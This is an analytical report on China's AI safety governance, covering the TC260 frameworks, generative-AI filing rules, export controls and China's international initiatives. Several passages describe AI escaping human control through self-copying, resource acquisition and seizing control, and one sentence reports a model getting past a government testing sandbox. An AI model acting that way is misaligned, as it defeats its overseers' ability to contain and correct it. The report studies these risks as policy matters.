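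The 2024 text has a single entry on "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The entry says AI could cause serious harm by making it much easier for people without specialist skills to develop, obtain and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers AI "designing cyber weapons that launch network attacks on a wide range of potential targets". A separate entry mentions password cracking, malicious code and phishing.

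The 2025 text describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". "Loss of control" here refers to the weapons knowledge, and the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants. According to the text's explanation, which Jiang quotes, developers train models on broad data that may include the basics of such weapons, and some models can also look up outside documents. The text warns that terrorists and extremists could use such models to gain the knowledge they need, and even to make and use the weapons, "undermining existing control regimes".

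Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 contained perhaps the most detailed Chinese government acknowledgement that training gives models dangerous knowledge. One of the countermeasures they quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0 in nearly the same words. It does not address the risk that version 2.0 added, because a model trained without that data could still look up a dangerous paper when someone asks.

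The law firm Linklaters connected version 2.0 with cyber threats ranging from attacks on AI models to the use of generative AI for malicious content and social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, includes an entry on AI escaping human control. It warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking outside power and "attempting to seize control from humans". An adjacent entry covers changing views of employment and fertility.

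The 2025 version, as Jiang quotes it, adds that "it cannot be excluded that AI may experience sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence". The rest of the passage is almost a copy of the earlier list, and ends with AI "vying with humanity for control". The addition matters for policy because a government that takes sudden leaps seriously cannot wait for warning signs, as it could if it expected gradual progress, and needs its safeguards ready beforehand. The drafters did not draw that conclusion in the passage, and "cannot be excluded" suggests that they thought the danger was remote.

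### How experts read version 2.0

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote the commentary on the CAC's website that raised human survival. He called the change a "major leap" in governance logic. In his view, the core aim had moved from preventing a list of risks to keeping the technology under human control, and the new class of derivative risks took the framework beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, similarly wrote in another commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, into policy considerations.

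Both of Hong's examples were in the 2024 text, so the danger was not new to Chinese policy documents, though he and Wang are right that the drafters gave human control a much more prominent place. Wang and Hong both wrote to explain and promote the framework, and Hong presented it to foreigners as proof of China's "openness and willingness to cooperate" on AI governance.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework is aimed mainly at a Chinese audience, although TC260 linked it to Xi's 2023 initiative for other governments and published an official English translation. The CAC released version 2.0 during its annual domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China promoted a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. The first framework had also led to Chinese standards within months, which suggests that it had a practical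 domestic purpose.

Their argument makes it likely that the drafters meant what they wrote, but it doesn't show which of the nearly thirty risks officials will act on first. Sheehan and Singer noted that China's binding AI rules had so far focused mainly on controlling politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they expected content control to remain the priority. The completed standards they mentioned deal with labels on AI-generated content. A standard for weapons risks or loss of control would be much stronger evidence that the government intends to act on the passages about catastrophic risks.

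### Standards, and version 3.0

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. In May 2026 it issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which stress human leadership over AI systems. World Internet Conference (2026) described them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they too are guidance. A national standard on generative AI services is already final and covers, among other things, keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, opens by questioning whether anyone can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

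Version 3.0, the most important successor, runs to about 80 pages in English, against 27 for version 1.0. It keeps the three risk classes, the principle on loss of control and a separate appendix on grading risks. The largest addition is an appendix on managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision instead of only answering questions. In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis on agents by saying that what they do online can now affect the physical world.

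The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then improves itself faster still. It says that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) such a self-accelerating trend, whereas the 2025 version said that a future leap could not be excluded. This is the clearest change of tone across the three versions. However, the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

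The same preface says that a leap in the automation and scale of AI-assisted cyberattacks is reshaping the balance between attackers and defenders. Version 1.0 mentioned automatic attacks only as something AI could make easier.

Officials and experts described enforcement to state media as a three-layer system. Companies assess themselves, third parties check the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks, according to Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A binding limit would need third-party checks and spot checks. But Li also praised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, for giving innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing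 for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails.

### An open-weight model under the framework

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen and can find unknown flaws in software. The company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it.

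Several of the framework's risks would apply at once. The model would spread weapons knowledge, help cyberattackers, and give criminals a base for a malicious model, and it might pass its defects on to every product other developers build from it. If it could also copy itself and acquire computing power, the entry on escape from human control would apply too.

The recommended measures apply both before and after a model's release. Before release, the company should keep sensitive weapons data out of training, test the model for safety, report problems and propose improvements. It should also check which defects would pass on to other people's products.

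The remaining measures depend on the company still running the model. It should remove features that people could abuse, trace what customers use the system for, and have a circuit breaker ready for extreme situations. Once the weights are public, it can do these things only to its own copy. Someone in another country could strip out the safeguards and run the model on private computers without the company knowing.

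Grading would not help a company much in deciding whether to publish its model. The company could measure how intelligent the model is, but the other two factors, where it is used and how many people use it, depend on what people do with the model after downloading it. A cautious company could assume the worst and choose the highest level, while one that wanted to publish could point out that its model had no users yet.

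If the company ignored all this advice, it would not face a fine or an order to stop under the framework. Chinese law might still apply, for instance if the company offered the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. Wen called the framework a 标尺 (yardstick) that regulators can use to judge a company even though it is not compulsory, and added that following it earns consumers' trust. A company in a regulated market might well comply for those reasons. However, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had voluntarily published the results of risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

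Version 3.0 does add prohibitions for open-source models. In the fuller transcript of 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the television presenter who interviewed Wen said that the new version draws "red lines" (红线) around downloading and using these models. As he described them, the lines restrict the people who download a model. In the example, however, the company's decision creates the danger, and the weights have already been released by the time a downloader crosses a red line.

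## What Chinese law already requires of AI developers

Chinese developers face no penalty for ignoring the AI Safety Governance Framework, but they cannot legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without going through the CAC. The main requirements are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a departmental rule that the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 1 lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among its legal grounds.

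### From a trained model to a public chatbot

Suppose a start-up has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a free app. It has to take roughly these steps:

1. Work out which duties apply. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" need a security assessment and a filing. The April 2023 draft would have sent every provider to the CAC for an assessment, as the Library of Congress noted. A general chatbot will usually meet the narrower test, since people can ask it about politics.
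2. Clean the training data. Article 7 allows only data from lawful sources, with consent or another legal basis for personal information. Under Article 8 the company must write clear rules for the people who label data and check samples of their work.
3. Test the model and write a safety report, following TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which later became the basis of a recommended national standard.
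4. File. The company sends the report to the CAC's provincial office with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and the provincial office passes the file to the central CAC. Article 17 also requires it to register its algorithm under Article 24 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration.
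5. Label the output. Article 12 refers to older rules on deepfakes, and separate labelling measures have applied since September 2025. Their Article 4 requires a label that people can see or hear, and Article 5 a hidden one in the file's metadata.
6. Keep watch after launch. Under Article 14 the company must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent it and report it to the authorities. Article 19 obliges it to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors.

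The penalties vary widely:

| Duty | Main provisions | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful training data | Interim Measures, Articles 7 and 8 | For grave privacy violations, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover |
| Assessment and filing | Interim Measures, Article 17; algorithm rules, Article 24 | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for an unregistered algorithm |
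| Labels | Interim Measures, Article 12; labelling measures, Articles 4 and 5 | Penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law |
| Removing illegal content | Interim Measures, Article 14; Cybersecurity Law | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| Cooperating with inspectors | Interim Measures, Article 19 | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service |

Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers regulators to the penalties in existing laws and sets no fines of its own. Where those laws provide no penalty, it lets regulators issue warnings and suspend the service. Suspension would probably hurt a company whose business is a chatbot more than most of the fines in those laws.

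Authorities enforce these rules. In April 2026 Tianjin officials punished platforms that had failed to label AI-generated content, and the CAC announced a four-month national campaign against abuses of AI applications, according to China AI News Digest (2026). On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies also issued a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. The final text was less strict than the draft overall but strengthened protections for children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

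### What the tests look for

TC260's 2024 document lists 31 risks for companies to test for. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover commercial wrongs, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers.

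The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each other risk. It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

A second test requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate questions, some of which are about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore cannot pass by training a chatbot to avoid politics.

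The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or hack a power grid, or a model resisting its operators. In the document's general provisions, TC260 advised companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test questions or pass mark to that advice. The CAC could probably still reject a model that explained how to culture a pathogen, because the list of risks has a catch-all entry for other illegal content, but a company would not have to check whether its model does this.

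The method is also unsuited to detecting loss of control, because it only grades answers. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the British AI Security Institute's sandbox (a closed test environment). A company could ask a model all 2,000 questions without learning that the model would do this.

Regulators have begun to address such behaviour in AI agents, though with weaker documents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

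The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on meetings with Chinese developers and officials at the July conference, describes the same priorities. It reports that the authorities still focus mainly on information security and content, and that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several of the Chinese people at those meetings argued that American limits on computing power leave less of it for testing. That may be true, but Chinese companies also want those limits lifted.

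If laboratories test mostly to comply, they have little reason to publish results voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had such a result at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests privately.

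### Models that stay inside the company

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption, also in Article 2, was not in the April 2023 draft. Under it, a laboratory could use its strongest model for a year to write code and help design the next model without filing anything. The CAC's filing system would not cover dangers that arise before release, such as the model copying itself to other computers or being stolen.

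China's cybersecurity and privacy laws apply to an AI developer's networks and data whether or not it has released anything. Since December 2023, national measures on ethics review have also required companies doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee. Outside experts must review some projects a second time, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. These reviews are the closest Chinese law comes to supervising development itself, but the measures set no capability level at which reviewers must reject a project.

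### The Cybersecurity Law, emergency plans and the missing AI law

Amendments that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main digital laws, took effect on 1 January 2026. Members of the legislature's Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). In the resulting Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision.

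These are all tasks for the state. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The other amendments probably matter more to companies. They raise the fines for cybersecurity violations and extend the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026).

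China's leaders added AI safety to the national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That September, TC260 published voluntary guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. The guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Once a disaster has begun, the Emergency Response Law lets local governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. They could presumably use this power to shut down a data centre, but only after the harm had started and at the discretion of the officials in charge.

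The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its 2025 plan. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, says China has instead built a patchwork of sector rules, technical standards and operational requirements.

Officials revived the idea of an AI law in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, Caixin reported. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that the government would speed up work on the law, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Wang Ruomeng repeated the promise on 3 November and said that the government also wanted safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI (全生命周期). Standards with that scope could cover development and close the gap for internal models. None of the three officials announced a date or a threshold.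 Scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a short law of principles that would leave the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China. Such a law could pass without settling whether any AI work must ever stop.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

The strongest sign of change came on 29 June 2026, when Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". Two weeks later the South China Morning Post reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) that Chinese authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for large models. But the concerns the article mentioned were data leaks and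 hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are far from the most dangerous things a model can do.

Other state-backed bodies had already gone further. Earlier in 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, and TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. The CAC could fairly easily make such a benchmark a condition of release by adding it to the tests companies must pass when they file. So far such benchmarks are voluntary, and in July Xiaomeng Lu still described China's requirements for foundation models as modest in the DigiChina forum.

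### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Foreign governments might expect CnAISDA, which calls itself China's counterpart to their AI safety institutes, to supply the testers for any testing regime. The official list of side events for the February 2025 Paris AI summit described it similarly, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. CnAISDA says its role is "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with such institutes abroad. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, identifies it as a research network and lists development before safety.

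"Network" is the more accurate word. Tsinghua University provides its address, telephone number and many of its leading staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, though DigiChina could not establish each person's role.

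The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT both evaluate AI systems, so the network has the skills for government testing. But it lacks authority because none of the rules described above gives it a task. Its visible work is mostly meetings. At WAIC in July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Its diplomatic role may also shrink, because Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the planned world AI organisation, now WAICO, would replace the network as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

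### The debate over open models

In the spring of 2026 Chinese officials became worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Around the same time, Chinese open-weight models came close to the best American ones.

In June and early July the commerce ministry led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. In May, a group of legal experts had proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file, that more advanced models should undergo a security review, and that the most sensitive frontier models should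 be released only inside China or not at all. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion.

The draft that followed on 16 October was much milder. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. They invited comments until 15 November. But starting immediately, and until the final list takes effect, anyone who sells or licenses a listed technology to a foreigner must first register the recipient, the intended use and the expected price. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

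Unlike the safety framework, the draft also sets numerical thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post about them by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A model is covered if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure for computing operations, but the Chinese thresholds apply to transferring a model abroad, and a company can exceed them within China without asking permission.

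The official explanation is partly about safety. The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited inherent and secondary risks and the need to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson's example of a technology the ministries want to ban from export was AI that writes and mutates malicious code, which the spokesperson said terrorists or other hostile groups could use against critical infrastructure. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, had expected this kind of reasoning. He told Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that some are too dangerous to release.

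Yet much of the draft better fits a fear of losing know-how. The same list includes techniques for making solar cells, which pose no risk of escaping human control. The ministry promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, and a threshold based on the world's top ten would likewise drop a model once ten better ones exist. A model that can help make a pathogen would still be just as dangerous then, though controlling it may achieve less once others have the same ability. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who gave preventing the outflow of core technologies as one reason for the controls.

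Under the draft, a company that wants to publish a controlled model openly receives a licence automatically, more or less as soon as it reports the release. Publishing gives the technology to foreign competitors and criminals alike, so a government mainly worried about either would have been strictest here. Officials seem to have valued the worldwide spread of Chinese models more. Companies also influenced the text. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI controls had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

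According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad by 22 October. Selling access to a controlled model through an app or a programming interface needs no export licence, because the technology stays in China. The export rules would therefore not apply if a foreign customer used the model for hacking, and only the company's own safeguards could prevent it.

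## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's programme of infrastructure and trade abroad. Chinese law binds companies in China, but internationally China has mostly made proposals on AI, and the later ones build on this initiative. Xi's speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), included only two sentences on AI, and the full two-page text of the initiative appeared separately. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* called that text the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance up to then.

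### Chip controls and a British summit

The day before Xi's speech, the American government tightened its October 2022 controls on AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rules added a limit on "performance density" to stop chip makers working around the old threshold. They also required licences for sales to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries elsewhere.

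Xi's drafters had probably finished the initiative by then, and its complaint about technology controls predated the new rules. On 18 July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told a Security Council briefing on AI that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct other countries' technology. The full speech is in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*.

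Zhang also spoke about severe risks, more bluntly than the initiative later did. He said the world must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He asked leading technology companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. A legal duty to do so would sometimes require a company to abandon a project, but Zhang did not say which technologies he meant, and his speech committed no other country. The initiative includes neither the stop button nor the advice to companies.

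Britain was meanwhile preparing a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November, and British politicians were arguing over whether China should attend. The former prime minister Liz Truss urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to reconsider the invitation, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, found the timing of the initiative striking. The timing let China arrive at the summit with its own proposal, which it had presented two weeks earlier to a forum of mostly friendly governments.

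### The eleven proposals

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains eleven proposals. The table sorts them by their main effect, although some would have more than one. The proposals listed as constraining other states would also constrain China.

| Proposal | Main effect | What it would require as law |
|---|---|---|
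| People-centred development | Promises benefits | Support for AI that helps with problems such as climate change |
| Respect for sovereignty | Constrains other states and their companies | Sellers obey the law of every country they serve; nobody uses AI to interfere in another country's politics |
| AI for good | Constrains other states | Joint action against terrorist and criminal misuse; "prudent" military use, which no court could easily measure |
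| Equal rights to develop AI | Constrains other states | An end to measures that hold back another country's AI, including many chip controls |
| Testing by risk level and human control | Constrains developers | Graded tests, traceable systems and constant human control |
| Privacy and data security | Constrains developers | Lawful collection and protection of personal data |
| Non-discrimination | Constrains developers | Checks for bias in data, algorithms and products |
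| Ethics first | Constrains developers | Ethics reviews and clear responsibility for harm |
| Wide participation and consensus | Constrains other states | No international rule without broad agreement |
| Technology for governing AI | Promises benefits | Investment in tools that reduce AI risks |
| A voice for developing countries | Promises benefits | Aid of no stated size, and talks about a UN institution |

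### Duties for developers

The proposal on testing and human control is most relevant to frontier AI. Governments would grade systems by risk and manage each grade differently, while developers would make their systems easier to explain and predict. In the Chinese text from the CAC, developers must "continuously improve" (不断提高) explainability, so a company that made slight progress every year would comply. The requirement for human control is absolute, since developers must ensure that AI "always" (始终) remains under it.

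Taken literally, this clause would be the strictest rule in the initiative, because a company that could not guarantee control of a system could not lawfully build it. But legislators would first have to decide what counts as proof of control, who runs the tests and what happens to a model that fails. China proposed nothing on any of these.

Concordia AI reported that in autumn 2023, scientists from China and several Western countries, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, called for mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, outside audits, and red lines that, if crossed, would lead governments to shut a system down.

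The Foreign Ministry did not treat human control as a main point either. Its launch-day summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), lists the initiative's "core components", but the demand that AI always remain under human control is not among them. The list includes opposition to exclusive groups, testing by risk level, and the hope that AI will be "controllable".

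Officials also tried to apply the initiative within China. According to SESEC, Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told a TC260 conference in early November that the initiative should guide standards development. TC260 released its first safety framework ten months later.

The English wording can mislead here too. In the proposal on people-centred development, "ensuring social security" translates 社会安全, which means the safety or security of society, not welfare benefits such as pensions. Huang noticed that the English version uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and thought China might be turning towards more practical concerns. The change in wording is weak evidence of this, since the Chinese word was *anquan* in both cases.

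### Duties for other states

China made sovereignty a separate principle in the initiative. In July, Zhang had asked only that countries be free to regulate AI according to their "national conditions". The English version requires companies to "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they serve, and the Chinese version also requires them to accept the jurisdiction of those laws (接受他国法律管辖). Under the Chinese wording, an American company selling a chatbot in Vietnam could not argue that only American authorities may punish it.

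China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". The Chinese text refers specifically to using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes, which in 2023 pointed mainly to the United States. Few governments would defend covert foreign propaganda, but an official could stretch "social order" to cover a foreign chatbot that accurately described a banned protest.

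Under the proposal on equal rights, every country has the same right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system". The last item matters most to China, because it means that one-party rule is no reason to withhold technology. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines", forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". American chip controls are the obvious target. In the Chinese version, China opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries and cutting off supply chains, but the English translation omits that word. The Chinese wording is harsher, but it would also give Washington a partial defence, since American officials say their controls are aimed at military uses.

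China too would need to justify its draft export controls of October 2026, which would withhold advanced AI technology from foreigners, but not technology already released as open source.

The consensus rule would limit what governments could agree on. China wants governments to proceed gradually, by consensus, and "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If all states had to follow this procedure, a single government that wanted to keep training larger models could block an international cap on training and call its refusal a difference in policy.

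### Promised benefits

In the initiative, China offers developing countries assistance, shared knowledge, open-source technology and more representation. If the promise of assistance were legally binding, it would cost China and other rich countries money, but the initiative gives no sum or timetable. China was also cautious about the UN. It supported "discussions" on an international institution that would "coordinate efforts" on development, security and governance, a commitment that a government could meet by attending the talks. This idea later led to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

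The Initiative's call for open-source technology conflicts with its demand for human control. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a strict law on control would forbid the release of the most capable open models. Someone who publishes a model for the whole world also cannot easily obey every country's laws, as the sovereignty proposal demands. The Initiative does not say which principle should take priority.

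### Bletchley

On 23 October, Zhang sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. Zhang's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* listed it under five agenda items, one of which was on the convention banning biological weapons. The initiative mentions misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal groups, but not biological weapons. Concordia AI thought the reference to terrorists might mean that China was interested in sharing information about such misuse.

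Nine days later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, addressed the opening session at Bletchley Park. Reuters reported that he repeated that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Concordia AI noted that he also called for AI to remain under human control.

China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration is far more specific about severe risks than the initiative. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and said that failing to align AI with human intentions could cause problems of control.

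In response, they agreed to study the risks together, build their own national policies and support an international research network. They said developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The declaration is not a treaty, so China acknowledged a catastrophic danger without accepting any limit on its laboratories. The signatories also accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances", which is much like China's own language.

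On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. China's absence does not show that it refused to take part. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry said Wu had attended that day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and he was missing from the official photograph. Britain declined to explain.

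### The 2024 resolution and the Shanghai Declaration

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, which had led the Assembly's first AI resolution in March. The resolution is non-binding and covers only civilian AI. It urges richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and technology transfer on agreed terms.

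The Assembly agreed almost nothing about severe risks. It recognised that "improper or malicious" design or use of AI could pose "potential risks and challenges", and that open-source models have risks as well as benefits. The resolution does not mention loss of control or weapons. One would not expect a resolution on capacity building to dwell on them, so the omission is weak evidence of China's priorities.

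In the UN resolution, member states added repeated commitments to human rights, a term the Chinese drafters had not used in the initiative. They left out the word "sovereignty" but asked for respect for national needs and policies. They also replaced China's attack on "unilateral coercive measures" with a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters the same day that American restrictions did not foster such an environment, and he criticised a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes the resolution as embodying the core principles of the initiative. That is true of the promises to developing countries, but China had to give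 up much of the rest to win American support.

Later that week, during WAIC, China issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). The declaration uses "we" throughout but does not list who that includes, so it is hard to tell which governments, if any, it commits.

The omission of catastrophic risk is more significant here because the declaration has a whole section on safety. That section covers data security, privacy, hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists for "illegal activities". It refers to "human decision-making and supervision" but not to loss of control or catastrophic harm. The declaration reduces testing by risk level to something for countries to consider "in light of their national conditions". Chinese officials were the hosts this time, eight months after Bletchley, and the language on frontier risks was weaker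 than in the text China had signed in Britain or in Zhang's speech to the Security Council.

### State control, chips and the missing voice

Critics see the initiative as an extension of Chinese internet policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* traces its language to "cyber sovereignty", Xi's doctrine that every state may regulate the internet as it chooses. In China that has meant censorship and surveillance, and the foundation warns that China will export both along with its AI. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, similarly argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control. For example, he says a language model from China might censor material on the right to protest wherever people used it.

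The text supports much of this. It protects states and their "social systems" in detail, while the individual rights it names are mainly privacy and freedom from discrimination. But the sovereignty clause would also apply to Chinese exporters. If Brazil required chatbots to answer questions about protests, the Chinese supplier in Basu's example would have to comply, and accept Brazilian jurisdiction if it did not.

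The complaint about chip controls is also plainly self-interested. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), an Australian commentary, objects that China itself uses trade, data and rare earths for national security purposes. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and argues that China will not cooperate substantially on AI unless it gets Western technology. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened the controls, which is some evidence against this. But signing required little of China, so it does not show whether China would accept a real limit while the controls remain.

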